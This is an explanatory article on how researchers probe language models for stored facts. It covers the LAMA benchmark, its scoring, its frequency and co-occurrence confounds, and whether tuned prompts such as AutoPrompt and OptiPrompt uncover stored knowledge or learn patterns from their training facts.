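# Where language models store facts about entities: LAMA-style probing and its extension to many languages

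## What does it mean for a language model to store a fact?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words, given the words around them. Developers train it on very large collections of text by adjusting its weights, the network's internal numbers, until its predictions fit the text. A current model asked where Dante was born will answer Florence, even without an encyclopedia to consult. Nobody entered the fact by hand, so the answer has to come from the weights. Researchers study how many such facts a model holds, how to test for them, and whether a particular fact can be traced to a specific part of the network. Much of this work goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which compared language models with databases of facts.

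### Facts as triples and as sentences

A knowledge base is a database of facts. A well-known example is Wikidata, which volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts. It held more than 123 million entries in October 2026. Each statement in Wikidata links an item to a value through a property, forming a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Each item has a numeric identifier and names in many languages, so looking up Dante's birthplace in Italian or Japanese leads to the same entry.

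Looking up a fact in a knowledge base requires an exact match. The query (Dante, born-in, X) returns whatever fills the third slot, but a query that names the relation wrongly returns nothing. In an example from Petroni and colleagues, a user who asks for "is-working-for" gets no correct answers because the database has "works-for".

A language model has no slots for the parts of a triple, so researchers write the triple as text, usually as a cloze prompt. This is a sentence with a blank in place of the object, such as "Dante was born in ___". The template "[X] was born in [Y]" produces the same kind of sentence for any other person. Petroni and colleagues define knowing a fact as filling in the blank correctly.

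### How a model fills the blank

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) gives the example of "preposterous", which might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous", and puts the usual vocabulary at 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. "Florence" is a single token for BERT, a model Google released in 2018, but the name of a small village may take several.

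BERT is a masked language model, which learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides. A generative model, the kind behind today's chatbots, learns to predict each token from those before it. A masked model estimates p(wᵢ | all the other tokens), while a generative model estimates p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) and multiplies these terms to get the probability of a whole text. Given "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265", a masked model can use the date to fill the blank. A generative model can use only the words before the blank, so prompts that probe it must put the blank at the end.

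Either way, the model ranks every token in the vocabulary by probability, and the top candidates can be close. For the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was also born in Florence, the larger version of BERT gave Rome and Florence the same log probability to one decimal place, with Rome just ahead. A test that scores only the top answer counts this as a miss.

BERT and current generative models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Given the prompt "Dante was born in", a generative model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. There are usually between 10 and 100 layers, according to Chang and Bergen. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state.

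Each layer changes a hidden state by adding to it twice. In simplified notation, following Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the two steps are m = h + Attention(h and the states before it) and then h′ = m + FeedForward(m). Attention computes how much each earlier position should count, and adds up transformed copies of the states found there in those proportions. At the word "in", it can draw heavily on the state at "Dante". (In a masked model it can draw on the words after the blank as well.)

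The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It compares the state m with a large set of learned vectors, one vector kᵤ for each unit u. A unit's activity is nᵤ = g(m · kᵤ), where g is a simple non-linear function. The layer's output is n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + …, where vᵤ is a second learned vector for unit u. Ferrando and colleagues relate this formula to Geva and colleagues' 2021 reading, in which the k vectors are keys that detect patterns and the v vectors are the contents of a memory. On that reading, some unit or group of units might respond to a state that stands for Dante and add a vector that favors Florence. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state at "in" by a matrix to get a score for every token, and converts the scores into probabilities.

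In standard generative transformers, only attention moves information between token positions (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). So if a feed-forward layer retrieves information about Dante at the tokens of his name, attention must carry it to the end of the prompt before it can affect the answer. Locating a fact therefore means identifying the token position as well as the layer.

A model's weights stay the same from prompt to prompt and contain everything it retains from training. Its hidden states exist only while it processes a particular text. Most methods examine the hidden states to infer what the weights store.

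### Produced, encoded, located

"The model stores the fact that Dante was born in Florence" can mean that the model can produce the fact, that it encodes the fact somewhere, or that it encodes the fact in a place one could identify. People often move from one of these claims to the next, but the evidence for each is different.

If storing a fact means being able to produce it, the evidence is the model's answers, but even then a single answer is weak evidence. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, note that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is ___" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ___" with Hamburg. They compare probing with five philosophical definitions of knowledge. Most probing studies come closest to treating knowledge as true belief. But the version of that view in *Defining Knowledge* requires a belief to cohere with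 the believer's other beliefs, which a single cloze prompt does not check. A model that completes the Dante sentence with Florence might still deny that Dante was born in Italy. The 100 philosophers and computer scientists surveyed for the paper disagreed about when a language model can be said to know anything. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) also finds no clear definition in use, and proposes borrowing the philosopher Davies's notion of tacit knowledge.

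*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results depend on the choice of prompts. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model gets it right more than half the time on at least one of two tasks that supply the original passage up to the missing name. It counts a fact as known only if the model passes that threshold on all four questions about it, two of which run backwards, from object to subject. By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. Even the "encoded" label is based on the model's answers, though under the most favorable conditions. It is strong evidence that the information is in the weights, but it doesn't show what form the information takes there.

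A model can recite a text and still fail almost every question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with 100,000 invented people, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes. They trained small generative models from scratch on one short biography per person, then trained them further on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had memorized the biographies, but their accuracy on the new questions was close to zero. Accuracy rose sharply when the training text included several wordings of each biography or shuffled its sentences.

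When the training text was varied, a simple classifier could read the birth city from the hidden state at the person's name. Without that variety, the information was spread over the other words of the biography, so a question that contained only the name did not retrieve it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) makes the same distinction more generally, between remembering a sentence about Paris and having the information in a form that no longer depends on that sentence.

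That experiment already uses a reading of internal states, the kind of evidence the second claim needs. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) quantified the comparison between outputs and internal states. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers and computed the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scored higher. They did this first with scores based on the model's output probabilities, then with scores from a classifier that received only hidden states. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions, the classifier did better, with a relative gain that averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

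One of their cases concerns the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. When asked who makes the bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, and it never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. But the classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first. This is good evidence that the model's states distinguish right answers from wrong ones when it is given a candidate answer. It is partly a matter of definition whether a fact should count as stored if the model can confirm it but never supplies it.

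The third claim, about where a fact is stored, has to be tested with interventions. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) explain that mainstream philosophical theories count a pattern of activity as a representation only if it carries the relevant information, affects behavior in a way that suits the task, and can be wrong. Successfully reading a fact from hidden states shows only that the first condition is met. They suggest that if someone threw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not represent the word.

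To meet the second condition, researchers change something inside the model and watch the output. They can switch units off or use activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another. Suppose a model completes "Dante was born in" with Florence and "Petrarch was born in" with Arezzo. The experimenter saves the internal states from the Dante run, then repeats the Petrarch run with one state replaced by the Dante state from the same layer and position. If the answer changes to Florence, that state carries information the model uses to name the city. Repeating the swap for each layer and position maps where the information passes. The map doesn't necessarily show where the information came from, because a state in a late layer may only relay what earlier weights put there.

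A fact may also have no single location in the model. Millière and Buckner point out that neural networks commonly spread one concept over many units and use one unit for many concepts, so switching off a unit disturbs more than the fact under study. A model could always get Dante's birthplace right without storing it in any one place.

### Two things called a probe

The word "probe" covers two different procedures. In a prompt-based probe, the experimenter trains nothing, gives the model a prompt such as "Dante was born in ___" and looks at how it ranks the possible answers. Some studies adjust the model's weights first. In their survey of the field, *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) put these in a separate category from studies of unchanged models, and warn that the data used for the adjustment may overlap with the test data.

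A classifier probe is a second, usually much smaller model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines it as a model that learns to predict a property from the hidden states the original model computes at some layer. To probe for birthplaces, one would collect the hidden states at thousands of people's names, train the classifier to predict their birth cities, and then test whether it predicts Florence for Dante, who was left out of the classifier's training data. Youssef and colleagues review a study that used the hidden states for pairs of countries to predict whether they share a border.

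A probing classifier may learn regularities from its own training examples and rely little on the model states it is supposed to read. Belinkov describes a check for this that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. They train the same classifier on randomly assigned labels, which it can get right only by memorizing, and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. Linear classifiers tend to score well on this check, while more complex ones tend to score badly. A more serious concern is that a classifier can find information the model never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training data in which a certain property was useless for the model's task, and a classifier could still learn to predict that property from the model's states.

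Prompting and classifiers therefore tend to produce different errors. Petroni and colleagues regard their prompt-based scores as a lower bound because better wording might have retrieved more facts, although a lucky guess also counts as correct. A classifier's score can include facts that the model doesn't use in its answers.

### One set of weights for many languages

A multilingual model is a single network trained on text in many languages. mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, was trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, and today's large generative models are also multilingual. All the languages share one token vocabulary and one set of weights, and the basic transformer design reserves no layers for particular languages.

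In Wikidata, the triple (Dante, born-in, Florence) exists once, with labels for each language. A multilingual model instead learns from sentences such as "Dante was born in Florence", "Dante nacque a Firenze" and "Dante wurde in Florenz geboren". These sentences share almost nothing except the name Dante, and the object is a different string of tokens in each. Training could lead the model to store the birthplace once in its weights, so that only the final choice of word depends on the language. The model could also learn three separate associations that happen to agree, or something in between that varies from fact to fact.

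Correct answers in all three languages would not show whether the model has a common store for the fact or a separate one for each language, because it may have read the fact in all three. Stronger evidence of sharing would be a model stating a fact in one language after seeing it only in another during training, or an intervention on the Italian run that changes the German answer. Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding French translations of English biographies could make the facts easier to extract. This is consistent with some sharing between languages, but shuffling the English sentences also helped, so the benefit may come from variety in the text rather than from a common store.

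## What did the LAMA probe measure, and what did it find?

LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) is a test that Petroni and colleagues built at Facebook AI Research and University College London to measure how much factual knowledge a language model can produce. They ran it on six models of the time without further training. The two strongest were the base and large versions of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million weights. In a 2023 survey, Youssef and colleagues found 44 datasets for probing facts and called LAMA the most prominent of those covering general knowledge.

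### Four collections of facts

LAMA's facts come from four sources. One of them, Google-RE, is a set of about 60,000 facts that people extracted from Wikipedia by hand. LAMA uses 5,527 of these, all about places of birth, dates of birth and places of death.

T-REx, the largest part of the probe, contributes 34,039 facts covering 41 Wikidata relations, such as capital, employer and native language, with at most 1,000 facts for each. In *T-REx*, Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018) built the parent dataset by matching 11 million Wikidata triples with the summaries of 3.09 million Wikipedia articles. They relied on distant supervision, which assumes that a text mentioning the entities in a triple probably states the fact. This assumption can fail for a single sentence. In their sample record for Andorra, the software links the fact that the official language is Catalan to the article's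 first sentence, where "Catalan" only labels a translation of the country's name. A later sentence does state the fact. LAMA takes its triples only from the most accurate of the three matching methods that Elsahar and colleagues used. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) gives the methods' accuracies as 0.98, 0.96 and 0.88.

ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge, adds 11,458 facts, such as "ravens can fly". The last source is SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The researchers picked 305 questions that make sense without the original passage and rewrote them as cloze prompts. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___". According to *KAMEL*, a later benchmark, most follow-up studies use only the T-REx part.

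### From a fact to a score

For Google-RE and T-REx, the researchers wrote one template by hand for each relation. They didn't need templates for ConceptNet because volunteers had already written sentences for its facts. The researchers only had to hide the object in each sentence.

Every object in LAMA is a single token. This rules out answers such as Andorra la Vella, the capital of Andorra, and is why LAMA drops two of Google-RE's five relations. Producing longer answers requires extra settings, such as how many partial answers to keep and how to compare answers of different lengths. Petroni and colleagues thought these settings would obscure what they wanted to measure. The published code, Facebook Research's *LAMA* (2019), accepts only one hidden token per sentence.

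The six models also had vocabularies of very different sizes, about 30,000 tokens for BERT and 800,000 for ELMo, an earlier, non-transformer model. A model with a larger vocabulary has more wrong words that it could rank above the right one. The researchers therefore had every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies shared.

Some prompts have several right answers, such as those asking which country borders another. Before ranking the candidates for a fact, the researchers removed the other valid objects listed in the data, so that a model would not lose credit for ranking one of them first. This works only when the data lists those other answers. *KAMEL* gives the example of Barack Obama, who speaks both English and Indonesian according to Wikidata. If the data lists only English, a model that ranks Indonesian first is marked wrong. Using only one of the three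 matching methods probably makes such gaps more common, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* adds triples from the other two to fill some of them.

The score is precision at k, or P@k. A fact counts as 1 if its object is among the model's top k candidates and as 0 otherwise. The researchers average these values within each relation and then average over the relations:

P@k = (1/|R|) · Σᵣ (hitsᵣ / |Dᵣ|)

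Here R is the set of relations, Dᵣ is the set of facts for relation r, and hitsᵣ is the number of those facts whose object is in the top k. Each relation has the same weight, regardless of how many facts it contains. On Google-RE, BERT-large's P@1 was 16.1% for places of birth, 1.4% for dates of birth and 14.0% for places of death, so its overall score is (16.1 + 1.4 + 14.0) / 3 = 10.5%.

For a fact about the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, for example, BERT-large ranked Rome just ahead of Florence, the recorded answer. The fact therefore counts as wrong under P@1 but correct under P@10. Both cities had a log probability of −1.8, followed by Naples at −1.9, Milan at −2.4 and Bologna at −2.5. If these are natural logarithms, Rome and Florence each had a probability of about 17%, and the five cities together had about 65%. All five are in Italy, which the composer's name alone might suggest.

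P@1 also counts a prediction as a miss when it differs from the recorded answer only in word form or spelling. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT-large's first choice was "dogs", but the recorded answer is "dog". It also placed the Australian politician Gordon Scholes in the "Labour" party, which LAMA spells "Labor".

### What BERT got right

On T-REx, BERT-large ranked the right object first for 32.3% of the facts, averaged over relations. The table compares both versions of BERT with the researchers' two baselines on these facts.

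| T-REx relations | Facts | Always the commonest object | Relation extraction, oracle linking | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (2) | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Many-to-one (23) | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many (16) | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| All (41) | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |

*P@1 in percent.*

Petroni and colleagues gave the most emphasis to their comparison with relation extraction, the usual way to build a knowledge base from text automatically. They had a 2017 relation extractor build a small database from the Wikipedia sentences matched to the test facts. On its own, the extractor scored 6.1%. An "oracle" version received credit for finding any triple with the right relation in a sentence, even if the subject or object was wrong. It scored 33.8%, barely above BERT-large, which was not given the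 sentences.

That is a striking result for a model that nobody had trained to answer such questions. But it shows only that BERT-large could compete with one extractor, which failed on about two thirds of the facts. Some of the extractor's sentences, like the first one about Andorra, may not have stated the fact it was supposed to find. BERT-large would compare much less well with a finished knowledge base like Wikidata, which would score 100% because the T-REx answers come from it.

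The scores vary widely by relation. The one-to-one group, where BERT-large got 74.5%, contains only "capital" and its inverse "capital of". Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, report that BERT-base got 72.2% on native languages but only 21.1% on places of birth, 6.8% on employers and 2.8% on diplomatic relations. Many-to-many relations are difficult partly because the marking can count a true answer as wrong. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", BERT-large ranked India first, which is true, but the recorded answer is Uganda.

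When BERT's first choice was wrong, it often still ranked the right object highly. The right object was among BERT's top ten choices for about 60% of the T-REx facts, and among its top hundred for about 80%. The wrong answers were usually of the right kind, such as a city for a birthplace.

The SQuAD prompts show the same pattern. DrQA, which searches Wikipedia for relevant passages and uses a trained reading component to pick out the answer, got 37.5% at P@1, more than twice BERT-large's 17.4%. At P@10 the scores were much closer, 63.5% and 57.1%. There are only 305 questions, so 17.4% is 53 right answers.

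BERT-large's 19.2% on ConceptNet is harder to interpret because common-sense prompts often have many reasonable answers. For "Birds have ___", the model ranked "wings" above the recorded answer, "feathers".

On Google-RE, BERT-large scored 10.5%, higher than the oracle extractor's 7.6%. But on dates of birth it scored only 1.4%, below the 1.9% it could have had by always giving the most common answer. In a follow-up by largely the same team, *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) put the relevant Wikipedia passage in front of each prompt, and BERT-large's score on dates of birth rose to 98.1%. So the template was clear enough for the model to complete when the passage supplied the date. Wikipedia was also part of BERT-large's training data, so many of these dates had probably appeared there, and the model either had not stored them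 or could not retrieve them from a name.

The follow-up paper expresses doubt that a fixed number of weights can reliably store and retrieve facts on the scale of Wikipedia. The doubt about storage now looks dated, given how much Calderon and colleagues found encoded in GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but those models still had trouble retrieving facts.

### How far above guessing?

The frequency baseline in the table scores 22.0% on T-REx without using the subject. It ranks objects by how often they are the answer for the relation in the test data. BERT-large beat it by only about 10 points, and the four other models scored below it, between 4.7% and 18.3%.

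The baseline does well because a few objects dominate some relations. According to Zhong and colleagues, the answer is Antarctica for 72% of the continent facts and French for 60% of the native-language facts.

Two of the 41 relations, both about capitals, also account for about a third of BERT-large's lead over the baseline, though they contain less than 3% of the facts. Without them, BERT-large would average about 30% and the baseline about 23%. On the 16 many-to-many relations, the gap is little more than 2 points.

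However, the baseline uses information that BERT lacks. It draws on the distribution of answers in the test itself, and its guesses always have the recorded form, such as "dog" rather than "dogs". LAMA's prompt for continents, "[X] is located in [Y]", doesn't indicate that the answer should be a continent, let alone that it is usually Antarctica. For Snowdon, BERT-base answered "Wales", which is correct, but the recorded answer is "Europe". BERT-base scored 25.4% on this relation, far below what it would have scored by always answering "Antarctica".

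BERT-large's small lead over the baseline means that its score of 32.3% can't be read as the share of facts it had learned about particular entities. The 10-point difference between the two scores isn't that share either, because BERT-large may have been right about many facts that the baseline missed and wrong about many that the baseline got right. Finding the share would require checking which facts BERT-large got right and what else could have led it to those answers.

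### Facts or familiar pairs of words?

Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT-large might not have "understood" the sentences behind its correct answers on Google-RE. It could have learned from them only which objects tend to appear with which subjects. For example, a model might link Conti with Florence because the two names often occur together, without having learned that he was born there.

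On T-REx, BERT-large did somewhat better when the object was common in its training text, with a correlation of 0.20 between the object's number of mentions and P@1. For the subject's number of mentions, the correlation was −0.05. This is a little surprising, because more text about a person or place should help if the model learns facts by reading about them. But the object's correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in P@1, and common words may just be easier to guess. The model's confidence predicted success better, with a correlation of 0.42 between the log probability of its first choice and P@1.

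These counts don't show how often a subject and an object appear together. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, measured this for the Pile, the 800 gigabytes of text used to train the generative models GPT-Neo and GPT-J. For each subject, they selected the candidate object that appeared with it in the most documents, without using the prompt. When the candidates were limited to the objects recorded for the relation, this rule got about 60% of their T-REx test facts right. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, did no better under the same restriction. The restriction helps the rule considerably, because it limits the candidates to the right kind of answer, such as cities, languages or companies.

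GPT-J's errors also fit the explanation. In 38% of them, the model chose a word that appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. For instance, it named Google as the owner of Bell Labs. Google appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, while Nokia, the recorded owner, appeared with it in 1,744.

Part of this evidence could also come from a model that had really learned its facts from documents that state them. If many documents state that Paris is the capital of France, the two names will co-occur often and the model will have many chances to learn the fact, so it would do best on pairs with high counts.

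Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to separate the two possibilities for BERT and related models, using T-REx facts from LAMA. They added prompts that take the same kind of answer but express a different relation. For example, they paired "[X] is located in [Y]" with "[X] is located next to the border with [Y]". A model that relies on familiar pairs should often give the same answer to both. They then compared the object that appears most often with each subject to the next most frequent one, adjusting for how often each pair occurs.

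They estimate that BERT-base is 18.5 percentage points more likely to answer with an object if it is the one that appears most often with the subject in the training text. For BERT-large, the increase is 19.8 points. They estimate that an exact statement of the fact in the training text adds only 3 and 4 points, respectively. The method assumes that the researchers have measured everything that affects both the counts and the answers, which they acknowledge they cannot test. The estimates also cover the altered prompts, so they don't give the share of correct answers on LAMA that come from co-occurrence. They are decent evidence that BERT used the shortcut Petroni and colleagues had worried about, but an effect of this size leaves many of its answers unexplained.

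### Is the score a lower bound?

Petroni and colleagues found that, for some relations, other templates worked better than the ones they used, so they claimed that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a language model knows.

BERT-base got none of LAMA's 966 citizenship facts right. LAMA's template, "[X] is [Y] citizen", is ungrammatical, and an adjective fits the blank better than a country name. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, the model answered "Danish", where the recorded answer is "Norway". In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, the wording "[X] is a citizen of [Y]" raised the model's score to 41.5%. Always naming the most common country would score only about 10%, so the model seems to have had information that the first wording didn't bring out.

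The experiment with added Wikipedia passages also suggests that LAMA underestimates how many facts a model stores. BERT-large scored only 62.6% on T-REx even when given the relevant passage. Some passages did not contain the answer, but part of the shortfall probably comes from unclear templates and strict marking, which would also make the probe miss facts the model has stored.

But the argument considers only one kind of error. A score can be written as

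facts scored as correct = facts known − known facts missed + unknown facts guessed

The score is a lower bound on what the model knows only if correct guesses don't outnumber the known facts that the test misses. Bad templates make the test miss more known facts, while dominant answers and familiar word pairs lead to more correct guesses. LAMA measures neither quantity, so it can't establish which is larger.

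Whether there are any "unknown facts guessed" depends on what it means to know a fact. If it means only filling in the blank correctly, as Petroni and colleagues define it, a right answer is never a guess and the lower bound holds automatically. But the bound is then little evidence that the model has learned anything about Dante or Conti in particular. If knowing a fact requires more than producing the right word, the lower bound needs evidence, and it could hold for citizenship but not for continents.

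Even a sound lower bound would apply only to the facts in the test. LAMA's facts all have one-token objects from a vocabulary that six models shared. This restriction favors well-known places, languages and companies. *KAMEL* covers more relations and includes longer names, dates and numbers. The generative models tested on both reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on KAMEL.

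If the LAMA score is a lower bound on the facts a model stores, a better prompt should bring it closer to the true figure, so finding better prompts was an obvious next step. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) was among the first studies to search for them automatically, using a separate set of Wikidata facts to choose among them.

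## Do tuned prompts find more facts, or learn the answers?

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers raised BERT-base's score on LAMA's T-REx facts from 31.1% to 48.6% by changing only the prompts. BERT may have already stored the extra facts, but the researchers found the prompts by training on other Wikidata facts, so some of the new correct answers may come from patterns in those facts.

### Three ways to tune a prompt

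*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* introduced LPAQA (LM Prompt And Query Archive), which keeps prompts in ordinary English. The researchers searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and object of a known fact, then made templates from the words linking them, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "[X] was born in [Y]". They also paraphrased templates by machine-translating them into German and back. For each relation, they tested the candidates on about 950 training facts that were not in LAMA and picked the most accurate.

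Small changes in a prompt's wording made a big difference. Replacing "[X] plays in [Y] position" with "[X] plays at [Y] position" added 23 points for that relation. For religion, replacing "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion" with "[X] who converted to [Y]" added 60 points.

With one prompt per relation, LPAQA's best score for BERT-base was 34.1%, the figure that later papers usually compare with their own. The LPAQA paper itself reports 39.6% because it also combines many prompts for the same relation. The combined score of a candidate object y for a subject x is

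s(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ · log p(y | x, tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the i-th prompt and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in whatever direction reduces the error, sets the weights to make the right objects in the training facts as probable as possible. The 39.6% comes from weighting mined and manual prompts together in this way.

If a fact counts as known when any of these prompts retrieves it, the score rises to 52.6%. But dozens of attempts at each fact also allow many more lucky guesses.

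The paper also gives a stricter average, which computes accuracy separately for each object so that common answers like French count no more than rare ones. The manual prompts and the single prompts behind the 34.1% both score 22.8% on this measure. The weighted combination scores 26.6%, a gain of 3.8 points instead of 8.5, so a good part of LPAQA's improvement was on common answers.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, gave up on readable prompts. Their prompt consists of the subject, a few "trigger" tokens that are the same for every fact in the relation, and the blank. The triggers start out as mask tokens, and the algorithm replaces them one at a time. It first computes the gradient of the right object's log probability with respect to the trigger's input vector, which shows how a small change to that vector would affect the probability. It then estimates the benefit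 of each possible replacement token w as

e(w) · ∇ log p(right object | prompt)

where e(w) is the token's input vector. Finally, it runs the model with the most promising tokens and keeps the one that works best.

For citizenship, AutoPrompt's search produced "[X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing [Y]". *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that machine-optimized prompts consist mainly of punctuation and nouns that are relatively rare in the training data. AutoPrompt scored 42.9% with five trigger tokens in its own paper. Zhong and colleagues got 42.2% from the same prompts, probably because their vocabulary was slightly different.

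Their own method, OptiPrompt, doesn't need tokens at all. It trains input vectors directly and puts them where the vectors for a prompt's words would go. In BERT-base each vector has 768 numbers, so a prompt of five vectors has 3,840 numbers to adjust. For a relation r, gradient descent minimizes the loss

Lᵣ = −(1/|Dᵣ|) · Σ log P(blank = o | tᵣ(s))

Here the sum runs over Dᵣ, the set of training pairs (s, o) of subject and object, and tᵣ(s) is the prompt with s inserted. The loss is low when the model gives the right objects a high probability. BERT's weights stay fixed. OptiPrompt did best when the vectors started from the words of LAMA's manual template, reaching 48.6%.

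### Patterns in the training facts

None of the training facts are in the test, so memorizing them would not help by itself. Learning that Dante was born in Florence should say nothing about where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues checked this assumption with two simple classifiers trained on the same facts as AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt. One always gives the relation's most common object in the training facts, and it got 17.3% of LAMA right. The other, a Naive Bayes classifier, also uses the tokens w₁, w₂, … in the subject's name. It chooses the object o with the highest value of

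P(o | r) · P(o | w₁) · P(o | w₂) · …

This classifier scored 24.6% without using a language model. It got 62% of the manufacturer facts right, because a product's name can include its maker's, as in "BMW E9". It also got 60% of the "member of" facts right, apparently by linking any name containing "football" with FIFA.

It also named the right country for Jens Evensen, the Norwegian for whom BERT-base had answered "Danish" with LAMA's template. OptiPrompt gets "Norway" too, but this is weak evidence that BERT had stored his citizenship, because a classifier given only his name reached the same answer.

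Zhong and colleagues then tested whether prompt tuning could exploit such patterns. They gave every weight in BERT a random value, so that it stored no facts, and tuned prompts for it. OptiPrompt still got about 17% of LAMA right, averaged over the relations, almost entirely by making the network give the most common training answer. AutoPrompt got none right. In a second control, they randomized only the input vectors and kept BERT's other trained weights. OptiPrompt then got about 20% right and AutoPrompt about 4%. When they trained all the weights of this second network on the facts used to tune the prompts, it got about 26% right, so the prompts had not captured everything that could be learned from the training facts.

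A few trained vectors can strongly affect a model's output. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes training one input vector so that a generative model reproduces a text of up to 1,568 tokens, or 792 random tokens. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) attributes this to how easily a vector can steer a model through attention, and argues that the vector does not contain a dense summary of the text's meaning. Making a model favor one common answer should take much less steering than reproducing a long text.

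The random-network control also helps compare models. On a subset of LAMA compatible with several models' vocabularies, OptiPrompt scored 52.7% with BERT-large and 50.8% with BERT-base. With random weights, it scored 19.3% with BERT-large and 19.9% with BERT-base. The larger network was no better at exploiting the training data, so BERT-large's small lead probably reflects more stored facts.

A trained model may be easier to steer toward common answers than a random one. AutoPrompt failed completely on the random network, but Zhong and colleagues found six relations for which its prompts made the real BERT give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. For "position held", the prompt "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [Y]" yields "bishop" for every test subject. Because 27% of the recorded answers are "bishop", AutoPrompt scores 27% on this relation, while the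 manual template scores 8%.

Shin and colleagues tried to prevent this by banning proper nouns and the training answers from the prompts, but the ban doesn't cover "consecrated". They acknowledge that AutoPrompt often just makes the majority answer more likely when the training data is very unbalanced. They cite the relation for an athlete's playing position as an example of its strengths, with the score rising from 0.5% to 41.7%. But "midfielder" is the right answer for 41.7% of those facts, and the model gives that answer almost every time with AutoPrompt's prompt. The six relations account for nearly a third of AutoPrompt's 11-point lead over the manual prompts.

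LPAQA's readable prompts can have the same problem. Its template for "position held" is "[X] has the position of a [Y]", which differs from LAMA's only in the added "a". BERT answers "bishop" for 51% of the subjects with this template, compared with 9.5% with LAMA's.

### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into "easy" and "hard" facts to see how much of the improvement could come from the training facts. A fact is easy if at least one of three models trained on those facts predicts it, and hard otherwise. The three models are the Naive Bayes classifier, a BERT that started with random input vectors, and a BERT that started with all its weights random.

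| Prompts | Easy (10,546 facts) | Hard (23,493) | All (34,039) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| LPAQA, single prompt | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

*P@1 in percent for BERT-base, averaged over relations.*

OptiPrompt beats the manual prompts by 34.1 points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. AutoPrompt beats them by 26.7 points on the easy facts and 2.4 on the hard ones. We would expect this pattern if much of the improvement came from the training facts, but it doesn't show that all of the improvement on easy facts did. The manual prompts weren't tuned on these facts and also do much better on the easy set, so BERT must be able to recall or guess some of those answers without tuning.

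The 8.7-point gain on the hard facts is the best evidence that tuning uncovers stored knowledge, but it is unevenly spread. Nearly two fifths of it comes from three relations: religion, continent and citizenship. The manual templates for these relations score only 1.4%, 3.0% and 0% on the hard facts. OptiPrompt raises the citizenship score to 39.0%, well above what a few common answers could explain. But LPAQA gets 31.9% on the same facts with the plain sentence "[X] is a citizen of [Y]", so most of this improvement only required fixing a bad template.

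Tuning often achieved little where the manual template was already good. BERT-base gets 21.1% of birthplaces with "[X] was born in [Y]" and 20.6% with OptiPrompt. On the two relations about capitals, OptiPrompt lowers the score from 68.0% to 59.6%. Nearly every capital is the answer only once, so the training facts are almost useless here, and Naive Bayes gets only 0.3%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for capitals and that these are hard to find by search. On the hard facts alone, OptiPrompt does worse than the manual templates for nine of the 41 relations.

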